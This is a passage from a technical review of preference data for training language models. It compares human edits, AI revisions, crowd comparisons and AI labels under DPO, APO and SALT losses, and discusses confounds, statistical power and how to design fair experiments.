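The better source depended on the loss function. With APO-zero, which raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, revisions beat judged pairs on both versions of the test. With DPO, judged pairs did much better than revisions on the June version and about as well on the August version.

The revisions' lead under APO-zero is also less certain than the best scores suggest. It shrinks from 3.0 points on the June version of the test to 0.6 on the August version, although the mean scores still differ by 2.2. Picking the best of 18 results on the test itself makes every gain look larger than it would be on new questions. The June version has 988 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone.

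On AlpacaEval, the judged pairs did slightly better with APO-zero and clearly better when each set was trained with the loss that worked best for it (7.63 against 5.08). D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers and because AlpacaEval's length correction can fail when nearly all of a model's answers are long.

TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, contributed 1.8 points of the 3.0-point June lead. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, the model trained on judged pairs led 64.3% to 58.7%. On the exam questions in MMLU, the model trained on revisions scored 39.0%, down from 43.7% before training.

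Another experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggests that it matters whether the model trains on a draft and its revision together. The APO-zero loss has a separate term for each text, so the two can be treated as separate examples, which would usually fall into different updates. When the researchers split the pairs this way, the best June gain from revisions fell from 7.65 to 1.40, while the gain from judged pairs fell only from 4.65 to 4.35. When both texts are in the same update, their opposing effects on the shared words may largely cancel, leaving the model to learn from the differences. But each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

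### Whether the stronger writer explains the gain

GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen texts in CLAIR, while Llama wrote them in the judged pairs. The revisions might therefore have helped only because a stronger model wrote them. The Stronger Preferred set tests this explanation, because its chosen texts also come from GPT-4-turbo but are not revisions.

These pairs usually made Llama worse. With APO-zero, even the best result was 1.70 points below the starting score in June and 4.85 below it in August. With DPO, the losses were 5.00 and 3.10 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most for DPO, but good chosen responses were not enough to prevent these losses.

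The GPT-4-turbo answers were still worth imitating, since SFT on them raised the best score by 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August. The problem was contrasting them with Llama's answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that two separately written answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and training with a preference loss will use any of those differences to distinguish them.

This is good evidence that having a strong model revise a draft works better than pairing the draft with an unrelated answer from the same model. It provides little evidence about self-correction, because Llama never revised its own drafts. A fifth set with Llama as the reviser would have tested whether the method works without a stronger model.

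### People mark the faults and the model rewrites them

CH-Wang and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to comparing crowd labels with self-correction. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators read two answers to each question, marked passages they liked or disliked, selected reasons such as "too wordy", and chose the better answer. Llama then rewrote the disliked passages from left to right, one per step, using the annotator's reasons and the source document.

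The annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so the 277 answers used in training produced 1,303 rewriting steps, each of which can form a preference pair. To keep the numbers equal, the researchers also trained on a sample of 277 steps and compared the result with training on 277 ordinary comparisons, 277 pairs in which only the first disliked passage had changed, and 277 pairs of an original answer and its final rewrite.

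They scored the resulting models on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. The intervals in the table are for each model's difference from the best model, as judged by people.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the gap | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on final rewrites only | | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
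| Human comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First rewrite only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Sample of rewriting steps | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All rewriting steps | 1,303 | 1634 | (best model) | 1629 |

With equal numbers of pairs, human judges rated the model trained on sampled steps 155 points above the one trained on human comparisons, which corresponds to winning 71% of the time. This evidence is limited because the judges made only 263 judgements on answers to 40 prompts, or about 12 for each possible pairing of the seven models, and the intervals for these two models overlap widely. The AI judge made 2,898 judgements and found a larger gap of 226 points, with intervals that do not overlap.

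Using nearly five times as many steps added only 14 points with human judges and 27 with the AI judge, and neither gain is statistically significant. The variety of the edits seems to have mattered more. The first-rewrite pairs and the sampled steps both contain one repair per pair, but the first-rewrite pairs, which cover only the earliest fault in each answer, scored 95 points lower with human judges and 167 lower with the AI judge.

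The models differ in two ways besides the source of their pairs. One is that only the models trained on rewrites first had SFT on the final versions. SFT alone did not improve the model's score, so it can't explain the gap by itself, but it may have made the later training more effective.

The loss also differed, because the researchers used whichever did best in validation for each source, which was DPO for the human comparisons and APO-down for the rewrites. This is fair, and the CLAIR results show why using a single loss might not be. But it means the scores compare whole training setups, and an unknown part of the gap is due to the loss.

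Annotators spent an average of 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they marked faults and gave reasons, only slightly more than the 419 seconds they spent when they just chose the better answer. Since each marked pair yields about ten preference pairs, the time per preference pair falls from 419 seconds to about 44. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against relying on this figure, because some preference pairs may improve the model more than others.

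The rewrites are a form of assisted self-correction in which people find the faults and the model fixes them. Like other model rewrites, they can't add facts that only a consultant would know.

### Human and AI labels for the same pairs

The cleanest of these comparisons keeps both texts in each pair and changes only the labels. Lee and colleagues did this with public datasets of summaries and chatbot answers that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, with reinforcement learning.

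Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on human labels to those from the SFT model 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. Neither difference between human and AI labels was statistically significant. When evaluators compared these two models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels in 50% of summaries and 52% of dialogues. On prompts meant to test for harmful answers, 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels.

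The AI labels agreed with the human ones in 78% of summary pairs, even though Lee and colleagues measured this only on pairs where the annotators had been confident. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the pairs instead, agreement fell to 62.7%, but evaluators still preferred summaries from the model trained on its labels over those from the SFT model 68% of the time. This fits the earlier point that random errors in labels partly average out.

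These results are for reinforcement learning with a reward model. DPO might respond differently to the same labels, because it has no separate reward model to smooth out errors before training. The results also don't show whether a person or a model would write a better revision, because each only picked the better text.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared human and automatic labels only on pairs where the two disagreed. In a set of about 5,200 pairs with human labels, automatic quality scores favoured the same answer as people in about 68%. On the remaining pairs, training on the automatic labels gave better results than training on the human ones. People's labels are probably least reliable on these disputed pairs, so the result does not show that automatic scores are more accurate in general.

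Mixing human and AI labels can save money, since Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. They found that combining the two gave no improvement over human labels alone, but thought other ways of combining them might work. Liu and colleagues' statistical review of RLHF describes newer work that uses a small set of good human labels to correct the bias in a large set of AI labels, with guarantees about how well this recovers human preferences. Researchers might similarly use a few professional edits to check thousands of AI revisions.

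### Editors trained on human edits

Wang and colleagues used the paid annotators' edits in HelpSteer3 to train a separate editing model, not to train the answering model with DPO. In their system, one model writes an answer, a feedback model comments on it and the editing model revises it. To compare human edits with self-correction, they replaced the trained editor with the answering model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which revised its own answers in response to comments from the same feedback model.

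| Editor | Arena Hard | MT Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 8.98 | 57.6 |
| Trained on human edits | 87.0 | 9.16 | 62.8 |
| The answering model itself | 85.4 | 8.94 | 66.2 |

The editor trained on human edits did better than self-editing on Arena Hard, which has difficult prompts, and on MT Bench, which has moderately difficult ones, but worse on the easy prompts in AlpacaEval. The Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the difference on that benchmark could be due to chance. The trained editor also started from a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and went through reinforcement learning as well as SFT, so the human edits were not the only difference between the two methods.

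After SFT alone, the editor returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments named clear problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to copy, since the human edits kept most of the original opening and copying therefore predicted most tokens correctly. They fixed this by training a reward model to prefer good edits to unchanged answers and to edits that ignored the comments, so answers that a developer might otherwise discard served as the rejected texts.

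### Clinicians' edits under different losses

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used production data from Abridge, a company whose software drafts notes from medical visits. Doctors and scribes had corrected the drafts for their own records, with no special instructions. The training set had 1,279 pairs of drafted and edited summaries from seven physicians. On average, the edits changed only 6.17% of the tokens.

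Yao and colleagues kept the edits the same and varied the loss. Their own method, sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT), lines up the two texts and treats each token according to what the editor did with it. Leaving out its adjustable weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -\sum_{t \in \text{kept or added}} \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{t \in \text{deleted}} \log(1 - p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$. If the probability of a deleted word falls from 0.7 to 0.01, its part of the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.01, and there is almost nothing left to gain by pushing it lower, unlike with DPO.

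The comparison of losses used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. ROUGE and METEOR measure word overlap with the clinicians' edited summaries. The last column shows the share of test pairs in which training favoured the edit over the draft.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR | Edit favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the edits | 0.381 | 0.203 | 0.292 | 36.8% |
| SALT | 0.394 | 0.215 | 0.320 | 59.1% |
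| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.379 | 0.210 | 0.301 | 48.4% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.372 | 0.191 | 0.291 | 53.2% |

SALT did best on every measure. Yao and colleagues say that DPO also beat SFT, but it did so on only some of the overlap scores with $\beta = 0.1$ and on none with $\beta = 0.5$. They attribute DPO's weaker results to its penalizing the whole rejected summary, including the many words that the clinician kept. SFT favoured the edit in only 36.8% of pairs, and it showed the same weakness on Berger and colleagues' Russian translations.

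SALT's lead may not hold for larger models. It also may not hold for a model trained on edits of its own drafts, because a different model, T5-small, wrote the drafts in this experiment. Scoring outputs by their overlap with the edited text favors imitation, which SALT trains for directly and DPO does not. The experiment shows that the choice of loss affects how much a model learns from production edits, but it does not show whether those edits are more useful than other pairs.

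Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper substitute called imitation edits, in which they paired the model's drafts with summaries that people had written independently, as if those were corrections. In these pairs, 45.59% of the tokens differed, over seven times as many as in the real edits. The researchers had to filter the pairs to keep training stable. Adding some of them to the real edits raised T5-small's ROUGE-1 score from 58.4 to 60.4, but the added pairs also increased the amount of training data.

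In a later project, *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) replaced the clinicians with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models corrected a weaker model's summaries of hospital notes, and also inserted errors into good summaries to create rejected texts. The researchers then trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on the pairs. DPO improved GPT-2's factual accuracy by 2.93%, and SALT improved it by 4.64%. For Llama 2, the gains were 1.35% with DPO and 2.04% with SALT. SALT therefore outperformed DPO with AI edits, as it had with human edits.

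The gains don't show which kind of editor is better, because the studies used different notes, tests and numbers of pairs. A fair comparison would have an AI revise the same 1,279 drafts that Abridge's clinicians edited, then train the same model separately on each set of edits. Yao and colleagues thought an AI editor was worth trying next, but noted that privacy rules make it hard to send medical data to an outside company's model. Running a model on Abridge's own computers would avoid that problem.

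## What equal numbers of pairs can and cannot show

Suppose a consulting firm trains one copy of its model on 1,000 of its consultants' edits and another on 1,000 crowd comparisons, with the same loss and settings. In a blind test, people prefer the first model's emails 60% of the time. The firm can conclude that these edits made a better training set than these comparisons for this model, loss and test. That is enough to choose between the two datasets. The firm can't conclude that edits generally teach a model more than comparisons do, or that the consultants' preferences caused the better result, because the two sets differ in several other ways.

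### What else differs between two sets of 1,000 pairs

The two sets of pairs may use different prompts, since the edits come from client work and the annotators may have seen general questions. Drawing both sets from the same requests helps, but edits produce pairs only when somebody changed the draft. In Berger and colleagues' Russian data, editors changed 43% of drafts, so 1,000 pairs required about 2,300 drafts. If annotators compared outputs for a random 1,000 of those 2,300 requests, their set would contain more easy requests, where the first draft was already good, than the edited set.

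The writers of the chosen texts may also differ in skill. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) found that such a difference had made AI feedback look more useful than it was. A common recipe at the time was SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, followed by preference training with the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. The second stage often raised win rates by more than 10 points, but mostly because it made up for the weaker writer in the first stage. Models trained only by SFT on GPT-4's own answers did as well or better.

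Pairs also differ in how much information they carry. A crowd comparison adds at most one bit. In the earlier example, the drafting model gave the consultant's words "an audit" a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, so her choice conveyed about 14 bits. Some of those bits may be arbitrary, because another wording might have pleased her equally well. Counting changed tokens instead of pairs wouldn't correct for these differences, since correcting one digit can matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

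How much the texts differ from the model's own writing depends on which model the developer trains. Huang and Goyal trained two models on the same pairs of answers from Gemma 2. Llama-3.2-1B had a slightly higher win rate on AlpacaEval with these pairs than with pairs of its own answers (24.6% against 22.8%), but LLaMA-2-7B had a much lower one (15.9% against 22.4%). The log-probability gap between the two texts in a pair may explain the reversal. Under Llama-3.2, the gap was smaller for Gemma's pairs than for the model's own pairs (85 against 120), while under LLaMA-2 it was larger (92 against 32). A ranking of sources based on one model may therefore not hold for another.

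Some pairs repeat much of the same evidence. Ranking four emails written for one request produces six pairs, but all six compare the same four texts. Four emails have only 24 possible orders, so the ranking provides at most 4.6 bits of information, while six independent pairs could provide six. A thousand edits by one consultant also overlap, because they reflect one person's taste even though they cover many requests.

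Which source of pairs trains the better model can depend on the loss, as it did when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared AI revisions with AI-judged pairs. If researchers choose the loss and learning rate separately for each source, as CH-Wang and colleagues did with the loss, they should try the same number of settings for every source.

Finally, the test may favour one source. Sharma and colleagues used the same model and prompt to judge training pairs and test answers, to give AI feedback its best chance. In an experiment that compared human edits with AI-judged pairs, this choice would favour the AI-judged pairs. Reference translations can also bias a test in either direction. Testing against old post-edits favours models that imitate them, but Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, suspect that independent references put models trained on edits at a disadvantage.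 Editors change acceptable wording, and a model that learns to do the same may match an independent translation less closely than the quality of its output warrants.

### Why better chosen texts could explain the win

Pan and colleagues make the strongest case that the writer's skill matters more than anything else in the pair. Their argument starts from the formula given earlier for where DPO training ends up, which one can derive in two steps. If the chosen and rejected texts are independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, then whenever the texts $a$ and $b$ meet in a pair, the chance that $a$ is the chosen one is

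$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right).$$

The DPO loss is lowest when the margin, $\beta[\rho(a)-\rho(b)]$, equals the expression inside the sigmoid. Each log-ratio $\rho(y)$ then equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant, which is the earlier formula in logarithmic form.

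The derivation doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. Training acts as if each text had a reward of $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, whatever the people who made the pairs wanted.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen texts limit how good the model can become, and that the rejected texts often matter little, because making them worse in ways the chosen texts never were barely changes the ratio for texts like the chosen ones. The first conclusion is clearest when the trained model copies $\pi_w$, which requires $\beta = 1$, but their experiments used $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, if a kind of email makes up 2% of the chosen texts and 1% of the rejected ones, the formula multiplies its probability by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, before rescaling. The model can therefore end up far beyond the chosen texts, as it did in the heading experiment by Geng and colleagues.

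The independence assumption fails for edits. Suppose half the drafts to Ms Okafor open with "Dear" and half with "Hello", and the consultant corrects only the date in each. Each greeting is then equally common among chosen and rejected texts, so according to the formula, training should not change the odds between them. But no pair compares a "Dear" email with a "Hello" email, so the loss does not depend on those odds. They could drift in either direction as a side effect of learning about dates.

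Pan and colleagues ran experiments that don't depend on the formula. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, collected five answers of different quality for each prompt, and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied the quality of one text in the pair while keeping the other fixed. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback prompts. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

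| Quality of the text that varies | Chosen text varies, rejected text is the worst | Rejected text varies, chosen text is the best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | |

Improving the chosen text from low to best added 10.7 points, while improving the rejected text from worst to high subtracted only 2.9. But a better chosen text also widens the quality gap between the two texts, so the middle column reflects the combined effect of both changes.

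Another experiment separated the effect of the chosen texts' quality from the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected texts. Raising the quality of both texts while holding the gap nearly constant added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. Keeping the chosen texts and using worse rejected ones, which widened the gap, added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. On school maths problems, the effects of chosen quality were smaller, at 0.7 and 2.8 points.

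Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and reached a different conclusion. They made 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes. Improving the chosen answers helped until the model that wrote them was about as good as Tülu, then made little difference. Training on pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model and either of the next two sizes made Tülu worse. The findings may be compatible if many of the weaker chosen texts in the experiments by Pan and colleagues were below Tülu's level. The two teams scored quality on different scales, so comparing their published averages can't test this explanation.

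In the consulting firm's case, the 60% win could have little to do with preferences, whichever result holds. The consultants edited every chosen text in the first set, whereas the model alone wrote those in the second. If the consultants write better than the model, their edits should do well in DPO even if an editor's judgement is no more informative than an annotator's.

The firm might then get most of the gain without using the drafts. Pan and colleagues prove that when the rejected texts are freshly sampled from the model being trained, DPO with a small $\beta$ comes close to SFT on the chosen texts plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. When they tested this on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8%.

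Their proof assumes independent texts, but its result also holds for edits at the first training step. Every pair has the same weight at that step, so the average DPO update raises the probability of the final texts and lowers that of the drafts by equal amounts. If the drafts are plain random samples from the model, and the average includes drafts that users left unedited, the drafts' contribution averages to zero. The update then points in the same direction as SFT on everything the users sent. In later steps the weights differ between pairs, and which draft led to which edit can start to matter.

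### Equal pairs, equal hours or equal money

Matching the number of pairs also does not account for the time each pair takes. In the onPanda study by Yang and colleagues, the mean times per prompt work out to about 748 seconds per edited pair and 114 seconds per ranked pair. The table extends these rates to 100 hours of work.

| Method | Time per pair | Prompts covered | Pairs | Answers good enough for SFT |
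|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-editing | 748 s | 510 | 480 | 510 |
| Ranking four answers | 114 s | 530 | 3,150 | 280 |
| Token-level correction | 69 s | 700 | 5,200 | 700 |

An experiment with equal numbers of pairs would use only 480 of the 3,150 ranking pairs. An experiment with equal hours would use all of them, although they come from only 530 prompts. If the developer counted finished answers, post-editing would be ahead of ranking. The rates come from a small study, and Yang and colleagues note that each method had its own software, so part of the difference may come from the interface.

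*Balancing the Budget* (2025), which studies how to divide a budget between SFT and preference data, quotes earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example and $0.67 for a human preference label. By those figures, a written answer costs at most about one and a half times as much as a comparison, whereas an edited pair took over six times as long as a ranked one in the onPanda study. The paper's own preference labels from GPT-4o cost about $0.0011 each in February 2025, so the price of one human label would have bought about 600 AI labels.

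Kreutzer and colleagues tested how the choice of unit affects a result. Ten people, most of them translation students, either corrected machine translations of TED talks or only marked the wrong words. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. The researchers then trained the translation system on roughly 1,040 sentences of each kind and measured how much its output differed from reference translations.

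| Training data | Translation edit rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 57.4 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 |
| All markings | 57.4 |

The two methods tied when compared on equal numbers of sentences, but marking did better for equal effort and became the more efficient choice after about five and a half hours of annotation. The translation system was an older kind, trained without DPO, but the same difference between equal numbers and equal effort applies to preference pairs.

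Production edits complicate any comparison by cost, because the firm has already paid for them. The consultant would have corrected the email to Ms Okafor whether or not anyone trained on it. The firm pays extra only to store the draft, obtain permission and filter out unsuitable edits. If the log already holds 20,000 edits, the 12 minutes needed to make a new one matter less than whether buying crowd comparisons would add anything to them. But the firm can't order more edits of a rare kind of email, since the supply depends on what clients need.

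### How many judgements a small difference needs

Even a fair experiment can miss a real difference if the test is too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions an experiment needs. Suppose judges compare two models' answers and pick one each time, and the better model's true win rate is $p$. The number of independent comparisons needed is then

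$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(p - 0.5)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and 0.25 is the variance of a verdict between two outputs when each is about equally likely to win.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | 3,100 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 70% | 50 |

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are just enough to detect a win rate of 55% between two models. The 263 human judgements in CH-Wang and colleagues' study would have been enough to reliably detect only a win rate of about 59% or more, even if they had all compared the same two models. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard language test sets are too small to detect many of the effects papers report.

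The comparisons must also be independent. If five people judge each of 620 prompts, the firm has 3,100 judgements, but people who see the same two emails tend to agree. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.3, those judgements give only as much information as about 1,400 independent ones. Miller found that on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, allowing for correlation within passages tripled the standard error.

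An AI judge can supply thousands of verdicts cheaply, but collecting more of them doesn't reduce its bias. Suppose that bias adds three points to one source's win rate. After 3,100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval extends only 1.75 points on each side of the estimate, so it will usually exclude the true value. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this kind of error in two applications, one of which rated the safety of chatbot answers. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large. In the safety ratings, most of the variance came from the choice of judge and hardly any from the wording of the prompt. Using three judges and three prompts halved the error at nine times the cost.

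All this applies only to the two trained models. Another 1,000 edits from the same firm, or the same edits in a different order, would produce a somewhat different model. If the win rate varied by three points between such models, no number of judges could establish a 2.5-point advantage from a single training run per source. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), which compares ways of choosing the same number of comparisons, accounts for this variation by drawing new candidates, generating new responses, rebuilding the training set and retraining the model with DPO for each repetition.

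### Designing a better experiment

A more informative experiment would start with several thousand drafts from the model that the firm will train. Consultants would already have edited all of them at work, and the log would contain the exact input the model had. Other consultants, crowd workers and a strong model would then edit the same drafts, seeing only that input. Annotators would also compare each draft with a second sample from the model to provide ordinary crowd comparisons for the same requests.

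Each contrast in the table changes as little as possible.

| Compare | With | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made at work | Other consultants' edits of the same drafts | Knowledge outside the model's input, or a stake in the result |
| Other consultants' edits | Crowd workers' edits | Professional skill |
| Crowd workers' edits | The model's edits | Human or machine revision |
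| DPO on the pairs | SFT on the edited texts alone | What the drafts add |
| Each edit paired with its own draft | Each edit paired with a fresh sample | The close match between the two texts |
| The editor's labels | Crowd or AI labels for the same pairs | Who judged the texts |
| The editor's labels | The same labels reversed | Whether the direction of the preference matters |

Each group of editors should contain several people, or one person's habits could be mistaken for an effect of skill. The first contrast alone cannot separate knowledge from motivation. To separate them, the firm could give some of the other consultants the missing facts, such as the reason for the auditors' delay, and see whether their edits become as useful as the originals.

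The last two rows keep every text fixed, so the writer's skill can't explain any difference. But relabeling the pairs may not change many labels. If crowd workers agree with the editor on 85% of 2,000 pairs, the two training sets differ in only 300 labels. Geng and colleagues ran a similar test on pairs of Qwen answers. They first assumed the larger model's answer was always better, then had GPT-4o label the same pairs. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs, and the models trained on them averaged 63.4 and 62.9 on 11 benchmarks.

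Reversing the labels is a harsher test. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the score fell to 63.2. In the heading experiment, training on reversed labels cut the number of headings per answer from about six to about one, while training on pairs with three headings in both texts left the number almost unchanged. If a model trained on reversed edits improved as much as one trained on the real edits, the firm would know that the editors' preferences had not caused the gain.

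The firm should repeat the main contrasts at several volumes, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pairs, and plot a curve for each source. One source may do better at 500 pairs and then level off while another keeps improving, so the result of a comparison at a single volume could depend on the volume chosen. More pairs are not always better, since Djuhera and colleagues built a selected mixture that outperformed larger individual datasets.

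The curves also show how many pairs from one source match one pair from another. Suppose the model reaches a 56% win rate over its untrained version with either 500 edits or 2,000 crowd comparisons. At that point on the curve, one edit has the same effect as four comparisons. If an edit takes as long as 6.5 comparisons, as in the onPanda study, comparisons are still the better use of an annotator's time, even though edits give a higher win rate for the same number of pairs. Edits already in the log are the better choice because they need no further annotator time.

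At least three losses are also necessary: plain DPO, a loss with a fixed target plus an SFT term, and SFT alone. If edits win only under a loss designed for similar texts, the result depends on both the data and the loss. Four groups of editors, four volumes, three losses and three repetitions make 144 training runs. Small models could keep this affordable. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) supports using small models to decide how to split a budget between SFT and DPO data, including when one kind costs more. Nobody has shown that a ranking of edits, comparisons and AI revisions also carries over from small models to large ones.

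Nine equally good models allow 36 pairwise comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would look significant by chance. *evalci* corrects for all the comparisons, not only those a researcher chooses to report. The firm could screen the models with several AI judges, then reserve human judgements for three or four comparisons it had named in advance.

Two groups should make those judgements without knowing which data trained which model. The product's users can tell whether an email suits their clients, and outsiders with no ties to the firm can tell whether it reads well to them. If the model trained on edits wins only among users, it has probably learned the firm's conventions, which is useful for the firm's own assistant but is weak evidence about other products. At $0.67 each, 3,100 judgements from outsiders would cost about $2,100 per contrast. The users' judgements would take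 up working hours, so the firm might settle for 780 judgements from users and accept that it could fail to detect a win rate below 55%.

A firm that can't afford all this could start by comparing DPO on its edits with SFT on the edited texts, because that requires no new annotation.
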